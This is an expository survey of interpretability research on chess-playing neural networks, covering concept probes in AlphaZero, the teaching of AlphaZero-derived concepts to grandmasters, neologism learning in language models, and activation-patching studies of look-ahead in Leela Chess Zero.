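A probe shows that a concept is readable, but not how it relates to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. To study this, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction and tried to predict the network's value output v from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the answer between −1 and 1, the same range as v. A concept with a large weight is a good predictor of the network's evaluation.

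When they used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn from books. These weights are averages over many positions, so the network may still value a particular knight at much more or less than three pawns, and the result is consistent with Hassabis's suggestion about fixed piece values. Some evidence suggests that the network does something like this. Late in training, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the later layers, which supports earlier observations that the two programs treat material differently.

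Among broader concepts, material came first. In the journal version, the weights of material and space (the safe squares behind a player's centre) differ clearly from zero after 2,000 steps. (In the preprint, material comes into use at 16,000 steps and space comes late.) King safety, threats and mobility appear only after 8,000 steps and become important from about 32,000.

Kramnik reached a similar account by studying games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he attributed to its much better evaluation of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. The copy from 128,000 steps also evaluated more accurately which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrificed piece, defend and win. The agreement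 matters because Kramnik looked only at moves, while the other analysis used only numbers from the network.

### Five centuries of openings

Human beginners also learn material first, but AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues compared its choice of first move with recorded games going back to 1475. They measured the variety of first moves in bits, from 0 for a player who always makes the same move to log₂ 20 = 4.32 for one who chooses evenly among White's 20 possible first moves.

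Early human players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares. First moves in the 135 recorded games from before 1800 have only 0.33 bits of variety. By the end of the twentieth century this had grown to 1.87 bits, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among four moves. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, became less varied as it trained. It started at 4.32 bits, because it gave every move about the same probability, and fell to an average of 2.86, equivalent to about seven moves. Most of this narrowing happened quickly. Four standard replies to the king's pawn opening together had 20 per cent of the probability at the start, and rose to 80 per cent between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, soon after the network had learned the value of the pieces.

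The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The human records come mostly from fairly expert players who learned from each other, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a complete beginner. Noise in AlphaZero's training also keeps the probability of every move above zero.

Separate training runs did not always lead to the same moves either. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies at the third move that experts now consider about equally good. Two runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, about 90 per cent of the probability, and two other runs gave nearly as much to the other reply. Yet when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run, the concepts developed in much the same way. AlphaZero's networks seem to converge on concepts more reliably than on moves, at least where the choice between moves makes little difference.

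### What the probes missed

The probes almost never reconstructed a concept completely. An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score means the probe left a quarter of the variation unexplained. The probes failed almost entirely on some concepts, many of which involved pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop.

Some probes may fail even though the network represents the concept. For example, the network might mark a threatened queen with a high activation at the queen's square. A sparse probe can use only some of the squares, so it would miss threats on the others. Concepts such as threats also involve judgement, so a low score could mean either that the network doesn't represent threats or that it evaluates them differently from Stockfish.

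To look for such disagreements, McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest errors for the total score, the worst 0.05 per cent. In all 12 of those where the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. In many of these positions the players were halfway through exchanging queens. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to account for the next capture because its search always continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network does need to account for it. The error therefore reflected a real difference between the programs. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so they had not picked it for its clear result. However, they expect many other errors to be merely failures of the probe.

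Probes also became less accurate in the later layers for several concepts. One was imbalance, Stockfish's score for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. A probe can read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may use imbalance as an intermediate result and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either explanation could also account for the decline that Lomasov and colleagues saw in their network, so the decline doesn't by itself show that foreign concepts have replaced the human ones.

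### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

McGrath and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. A probe may succeed because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for example, might partly be detecting whether the queens are still on the board, since kings are in more danger when they are. Testing the probe on new positions from human games would not reveal this, because king safety and the presence of queens are related there too. Predicting the value output from concepts has the same weakness.

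The usual remedy is to change one thing and see what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. In the researchers' example, a queen shields its king from an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, as others later did with Leela Chess Zero, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

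A study of the board game Hex came closer to testing whether a network uses the concepts found in it. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) probed an AlphaZero-style program trained on Hex for nine patterns that people teach to new players. One is the bridge, two of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

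Lovering and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on scrambled boards, then built positions in which the program would win only if it responded correctly. In the bridge positions, it had to fill the second cell when the opponent took the first. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. The search found the right moves earlier in training than the network did, which suggests that the concepts began in the search and later passed into the network.

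These tests show that the program can act as the concept requires, but not that it does so because of the activations the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues concede that they never checked whether a failure to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake there.

### Concepts that nobody has written down

The chess study depended on more than 200 concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. Few other fields have anything like this. A radiologist may recognise suspicious-looking tissue without being able to write a formula for it, so researchers would need experts to label thousands of scans before they could train a probe. Even then, a probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. The probes used on AlphaZero could not have found concepts foreign to humans, so their success in finding human ones is not evidence against Olah's conjecture.

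McGrath and colleagues made a start on a method that needs no list of concepts. Each layer has 256 activations for every square of the board. The researchers looked for 36 recurring patterns of activation, called factors, such that adding them together in different amounts would closely reproduce the activations at any square:

activations at a square ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

The factors f are the same for all squares and positions in a layer, while the amounts ω vary and cannot be negative. The procedure, non-negative matrix factorisation, uses no chess knowledge. The researchers then coloured each square of a board by the amount of one factor and tried to work out what the factor represented.

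The researchers could interpret some factors. One in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Others traced diagonal moves of up to three squares in the first layer and longer ones in later layers. But the researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. They suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier layers. If AlphaZero has any foreign concepts, they might also be in these later layers.

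Newer methods break activations into many more parts. *Chessformer* (2026) applies one to a chess network called Maia-3 and reports that the features are highly interpretable and cover a rich set of chess concepts. Maia networks learn to predict human players' moves, though, so finding human concepts in one is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

A person still has to interpret each feature, and will most easily name the ones that match something familiar. Schut and colleagues make a similar criticism of players who distil patterns from AlphaZero's games. They argue that looking at a machine through human knowledge limits what the players can discover.

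## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts without starting from a list of human ideas, then tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best chess players. All four solved more puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues present this result more cautiously in the 2025 journal article than in the 2023 preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they say they show that hidden knowledge can be extracted from such systems. In the journal abstract, they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

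### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

The method uses AlphaZero's search as well as its network. Schut and colleagues assumed that when the search selects one line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) over another, the choice reflects a plan, and at least one concept motivates that plan.

In one of the researchers' positions, Black's king stands on f8. (Squares are named by column, a to h from White's left, and by row, 1 to 8 from White's side.) White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and eases the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The idea appears only over several moves, so the researchers had to compare sequences of positions.

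They took the line that AlphaZero preferred and another that the search had examined and rated worse. They then recorded the network's activations for the positions in both. They represented a concept as a list of weights v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding the results, written v · z, measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. For each concept, the researchers solved this problem:

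minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present throughout the preferred line than in the rejected one. As with the earlier probes, keeping the weights small leaves only a few activations in use. In practice, the condition must also require a positive gap between the two sides, because otherwise weights of zero would always satisfy it.

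Suppose the layer has three activations and the required gap is 1. After the first move, the activations are (2, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) in the rejected one. After the second move, they are (3, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) meet both conditions, since the first activation is higher in the preferred line by 1 and then by 2. After the first move, the lines differ only in that activation, so its weight must be at least 1, and (1, 0, 0) is the smallest solution. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the problem is convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

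A preferred line may also avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for these cases. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later from the preferred one, because each extra comparison rules out some weights that fit the first pair by chance.

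The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training by focusing on positions from its games where two versions of the network ranked different moves best. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations and that one concept can explain a plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts with a more complicated form, and that several concepts may contribute to one plan.

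### Keeping what a weaker network could learn

Solving the problem gives a candidate concept, but its weights might represent an idea that players already know, or they might fit only one position. Schut and colleagues define a concept as useful knowledge, so they kept a candidate only if it could help another chess-playing system. They used earlier copies of AlphaZero's network as the students.

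For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They called these positions prototypes and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was the latest saved copy of the network that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. This gave them a student that could play chess but did not yet seem to know the concept. They trained it by minimising

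loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training prototypes x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when teacher and student give every move the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ. Afterwards the researchers counted how often the two networks chose the same move in the test positions.

Because a weak network might improve after copying a strong one on any positions, the researchers trained comparison students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

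The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. This is good evidence that the prototypes are useful lessons, but it makes it harder to say that each set teaches one separate concept, because some of the benefit may come from general chess skill that the prototypes teach unusually well.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. According to the journal article, the figure results from the rule for choosing a student, which required a saved network with less than 20 per cent agreement. The figure is therefore a share of candidate vectors, many of which may never have represented a general idea. It does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach.

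### Looking for what human games lack

A useful concept may not be new to people. To check this, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters, using the same network to process both. They first computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two.

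The researchers used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, the activations had rank 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards had rank 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so greater variety in the positions does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers therefore searched these two layers for new concepts.

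The difference at layer 19 means that AlphaZero's games use at least 412 directions that the human games do not. These are not 412 new concepts, because a direction that barely matters adds as much to the rank as one that decides games. Some directions may also reflect odd positions that people avoid for good reasons.

The researchers then gave each remaining candidate a novelty score:

novelty = min‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

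The vectors h₁, h₂ and so on are basic directions taken from human games, and a₁, a₂ and so on are directions from AlphaZero's games. The coefficients β and γ combine the directions to reproduce the candidate v as closely as possible. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08. Both reconstructions use the same number of directions, so AlphaZero's higher rank gives it no advantage. The researchers kept a candidate only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried.

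This second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teachability test and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

Passing the novelty test is weak evidence that a concept belongs to M − H, the knowledge the machine has and people lack. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so they would tend to fit those games better than human games even if the ideas were familiar. Human games also don't record everything grandmasters know, because a player may understand a plan but reject it, or see it only in private analysis. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test partly because describing a new concept in words makes it resemble old ones.

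### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were among the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Hewitt and colleagues report that each had won a world title, in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. The researchers gave each player a different set of three or four concepts, and each test included four puzzles per concept.

In the first phase, the players tried to find the right continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never labelled the concepts or explained them in words, so the players had to work out any common idea from the examples. Chess teachers often use puzzles on a single theme in a similar way.

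| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The percentages for each player come from the preprint. The journal article gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the increase it reports, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.

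The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that players may have overthought some positions. With only four puzzles before and four after, a single hard position could turn an improvement into a tie. So a lack of improvement is poor evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding.

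### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

The grandmaster who studied one of the concepts solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third. In one of the early puzzles, the player wanted to put White's bishop on e3 at move 9, a natural choice that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5.

In AlphaZero's line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has spent one extra move, so the only difference from the grandmaster's version is the black pawn on h6. Black castles. White's knight then captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's knight moves to g4. White captures the knight with a pawn, allowing a black bishop to take the queen, and then takes the bishop.

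White has given up a queen, which players usually count as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing pieces, but stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. If that pawn were not on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The bishop's detour to g5 makes sense only to someone who sees that the pawn move will matter five moves later.

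Players already know about provoking weaknesses in the opponent's pawns and about queen sacrifices, although most queen sacrifices win something quickly. Schut and colleagues consider combining the two ideas new. They speculate that people learn which ideas usually suit which positions and so dismiss some combinations early, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. AlphaZero also switches more readily than people between playing on the two sides of the board.

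In a second puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to d2 and later offers a pawn by pushing it to b4, near White's king on b1. The push opens the position at a bad time for Black. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain that the queen move stops a knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and prepares the push to b4, which they called "not natural". These are reasons another player could check, so the grandmaster did more than memorise a move.

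The concept that the two puzzles share is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats against weaknesses to reach long-term goals and restrict the opponent, often while improving the position of White's pieces. They warn that this description may be incomplete. They also fitted a graph to the discovered vector and many human concepts, which linked the vector to space and to recapturing material. Those links help to relate the concept to ideas that players know, but a player could not use them to find the bishop move to g5. A grandmaster may be able to follow each plan without learning the general concept that the vector represents.

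### Other explanations for the improvement

The journal article reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three stayed level, two declined and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error would be at least about 0.32. That minimum comes from the least varied set of results possible, which is five gains of two, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.32, so the correction would not rule out an improvement.

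A simpler calculation gives a less certain result. Results changed on ten concepts and improved on eight of them. If gains and losses had been equally likely, eight or more of the ten would have improved about 5.5 per cent of the time. The first grandmaster also contributed five of the 11 extra solutions. The other three players together went from 13 solutions out of 40 to 19.

The study had no control group, so even a reliable improvement would not show what caused it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have led players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. A player who had just missed several quiet moves might consider more of them in the next set without having learned any particular concept. The researchers argue that grandmasters are less affected by this because they already search for unusual ideas. That is plausible, but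 the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that this player's usual search was missing something.

Some student networks trained on random positions with AlphaZero's answers, so the researchers could measure how much better the prototypes worked. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. A similar test for people would show one group the solutions for a concept and another group equally surprising AlphaZero solutions for unrelated concepts, then give both groups the same new puzzles. No two grandmasters studied the same concepts, so a concept's difficulty also can't be separated from a player's ability. Schut and colleagues chose this design to cover more concepts in the limited time they had with four elite players.

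Random assignment makes it less likely that the later puzzles were systematically easier, but small sets can still differ by chance. A larger study could reverse the order of the two sets for half its participants. It could also test the players again weeks later, or in games where nobody has told them an unusual move is available.

The researchers counted a solution as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how far players came to agree with AlphaZero. Because the program plays so well, agreeing with it usually means choosing a strong move, but it isn't the same as winning more games. AlphaZero's choice also depends on excellent play later. A person who cannot find the follow-up to the queen sacrifice might do better with the grandmaster's original bishop move. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero trains to play optimally, while human players may exploit an opponent's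 tiredness or shortage of time.

The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, which limits what the study can show about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. If AlphaZero has concepts that are useful only in combination, or that cannot be taught with a short set of examples, the first filter would probably have removed them. People would also be most likely to fail to learn these concepts. The study supports the claim that people can learn some unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, but because candidates were discarded, it does not show how common such ideas are.

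Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the researchers withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But they published all the positions from the human study, so another team could give those positions to more players with a proper control group.

### Giving machine concepts names

The grandmasters could draw on years of shared vocabulary to interpret AlphaZero's lines, but the concepts themselves remained unnamed lists of weights. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words, or neologisms, for concepts like these. They give the example of two grandmasters discussing a game with words such as "fork" and "pin", which stand for patterns that would otherwise take a long explanation. Understanding AlphaZero should require a similar vocabulary for patterns that players have not yet named.

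In their view, a good word also has the right level of detail. The statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is true but too general to help people predict or control much. A record of every activation is too detailed. A word such as "pin" is specific enough to guide a decision and general enough to use in many games.

Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, though they accept that existing language may already be able to describe anything, even if the description is long. They say short words are easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word would also help researchers remember that a machine's version of a familiar idea may differ from the human one. But it would be useful only if people could learn what it meant.

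The researchers tried this with a language model, a network that produces text one piece at a time. The model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a new word, put it into ordinary requests and trained only its embedding, leaving every other parameter fixed. They trained it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The new word came to stand for whatever distinguished the preferred responses, much as Schut and colleagues' vector stands for a difference between lines of chess.

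In one experiment, researchers created a new word for "good" by the standards of Gemma, a Google language model. They sampled several responses to each request, had Gemma score them out of 5, and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They then used the word to ask for responses that were extremely good or extremely not good in this sense. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 on average and the second 3.2. Asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, mentioning hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses, so the word gave the researchers a clue to how Gemma scored responses. The difference in scores was modest, though, and Gemma gave most responses a 4.

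### Words that work only for the machine

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could also explain such a word. They trained new words in a small version of Gemma for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On 100 new questions, the words moved Gemma's responses, on average, 92 per cent of the way from its normal responses to the training examples.

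The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked the answers with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a request with Gemma's description of it. If the description captures what the word does, the responses should change as they do with the word itself. Longer descriptions reproduced 83 per cent of the difference on average, but the results varied by concept. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the word itself reproduced 103 per cent of the difference and the description only 32 per cent.

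The first synonym that Gemma gave for each word did much worse, averaging 25 per cent. But in an informal experiment, one synonym unexpectedly shortened responses. The researchers had trained Gemma on a new word that produced single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had not been trained on the new word.

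Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that produces the same behaviour in a model. A person who read "lack answer" would be unlikely to expect a short but correct recipe. Plug-in evaluation therefore shows that a description works on the model, but not that a person would understand it. In the grandmaster study, by contrast, researchers tested people directly but could only guess what the common concept was.

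The same researchers tried a harder concept, closer to the problem of learning from a more capable system. They trained one new word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability, along with words for shorter responses and for responses with numbers. Gemma could follow requests that combined these words in different ways. Giving Gemma a few examples in the request did not generally produce the higher-probability responses. The method transferred a preference from one model to another without requiring anyone to understand it.

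### Models as teachers

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not question the program. A player who wondered why the bishop should not go straight to e3 could find out only if the printed lines covered that move. Schut and colleagues propose an interactive version in which players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Each player had a fixed amount of time, and they think more time might have led to deeper insights.

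Language models allow a fuller exchange because they can answer in words and change an explanation when a user misunderstands it. Interpretability researchers have begun to use the term agentic interpretability for conversations in which a model helps its user understand it, adapting to what the user already knows. The model could choose examples for each student, whereas the chess study gave its players a fixed set. But this approach relies on the model's cooperation, and a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't.

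The chess study tested whether players understood an idea by having them apply it, without help, to positions they had not seen. For new words, Hewitt and colleagues propose testing whether people can use a word to get something they want. Suppose a word named a model's idea of a good answer, which matched the human one except that it favoured length. A user who understood the word could ask for good answers that were also short, then check whether the responses were both.

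Both tests become harder to interpret when the lesson is a conversation. Students who ask different questions receive different lessons, so a poor result could come from the concept, the explanation or the student's choice of questions. A student might also pick up hints about the expected answers without learning the concept. Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing students taught the right concept with students who had an equally long conversation about a different one. They would have to keep the test puzzles out of both conversations.

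## Tracing how Leela Chess Zero chooses a move

Outsiders have no access to AlphaZero's network, but anyone can download a network from its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), and change any of the numbers inside it while it processes a position.

Researchers mostly study the network's policy output without the tree search. The network is strong even on its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that one version has a rating of more than 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

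That version is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 100 million parameters in 15 layers. It processes the board as a series of 64 squares, much as a language model processes text as a series of word fragments. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which every layer updates in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information passes to each square from every other. In the second step, a feed-forward network updates each square's activations separately.

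The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares where those moves start and land, so they looked there.

### Patching, ablation and layer-by-layer readout

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change some activations and see what happens to the output.

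Activation patching needs two positions. The "clean" one is a puzzle with a single best move. The "corrupted" one differs by a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils this move. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean position, but at one square in one layer, substitute the saved activations.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the probability p of the best move falls.

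A large fall means the original activations held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.88, for example, lowers a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

The corruption determines what the experiment can detect. Removing a queen would change activations all over the board, so it wouldn't isolate anything specific. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to the position and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of Leela. Such changes are more likely to involve computations that only the stronger network can do.

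Ablation sets chosen values to zero and lets the run continue. It can cut a single connection between two squares, but the network might never produce a zero there. Patching instead uses activations from a real position, although the mixture of two positions is still artificial.

The third method, the logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and pass the result to the policy output. That output was trained to work only with the last layer, so researchers have to check that readouts from earlier layers make sense.

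### Future moves inside the network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They removed the ones the weaker network solved and the ones Leela failed, which left about 22,500. They count each player's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 (first move), Black takes it with a pawn (second) and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (third).

If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about the rook's future square, h4, should affect the choice. Patching confirmed this pattern across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential of the other squares cut them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's destination, which have obvious effects.

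One attention head, L12H12, seemed to carry this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When the researchers set the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such weights for each position. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

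Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that these heads carry away from the third move's square, which in the example kept the network from detecting what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking it lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. They also trained a probe that predicted the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

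This was the first evidence that a strong chess network represents its own future moves without a search program, but it applies to a selected group of positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

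### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares the moves land on. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. In a "123" puzzle, all three land on different squares.

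The results depended heavily on the puzzle type. Patching the whole output of L12H12 reduced the log odds by 0.73 in puzzles of type 112, the largest effect of any head in any three-move type. L12H12 mattered less in the other types, and no single head mattered much in type 123. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in type 11223 and almost none in type 11233. For the seventh move, patching had little effect and probes did only slightly better than on a random network, so Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

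Patching the square where the opponent's move landed had no significant direct effect when no other move shared that square, although probes could identify these squares accurately. The network may use this information in a form that patching one square doesn't disturb. Jenner and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the opponent's replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious.

To find out whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. About 600 of four million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compared the two lines.

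Cruz says he cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The same arrangements of squares had similar effects at moves one to three and three to five, which suggests a general method rather than a separate one for each depth. But a network could also learn a general pattern such as "a sacrifice here allows a check there" without working out the position in between. The difference would matter most in positions unlike those in training, and Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

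### Correct moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they revised in 2026, read out a move from every layer of the same network. To check that these readouts meant something, they had the layers play against each other. The input alone had a rating of 351. The rating reached 993 at layer 5, rose slowly to 1,117 at layer 11, then climbed to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (The numbering runs from 0 to 14.)

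Later layers can replace an earlier choice as well as strengthen it. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move was a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and, only in the final output, the knight sacrifice that forces checkmate.

In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in later ones. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, they found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so it could continue the winning line.

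In one forgotten puzzle, Black can win material by capturing on g4 with a rook and giving the rook up. The network's probabilities changed as follows:

| Black's move | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 72% | 72% | 88% | 87% | 61% | 12% |
| Rook to f1 | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| Rook to h1 | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

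The two moves that overtook the capture keep the rook safe. Yet when Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after each move, its value output gave Black a 98 per cent chance of winning after the capture and predicted a loss for Black after either alternative. Across all forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0 per cent of cases. Its task is easier than the policy output's because it evaluates a position in which the sacrifice has already been played.

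Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether a breakdown in look-ahead could explain these errors. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The correct move still ranked first in 63.4 per cent of the puzzles after the last layer's attention step, so most of the reversals happen in the feed-forward step that follows.

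### A learned preference for safe play

The network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles. To see whether it was becoming more cautious, Sandmann and colleagues calculated each layer's preference for concepts such as king safety:

preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is Stockfish's score for the concept. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to a move that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers put more weight on threats against the opponent, while late layers put more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

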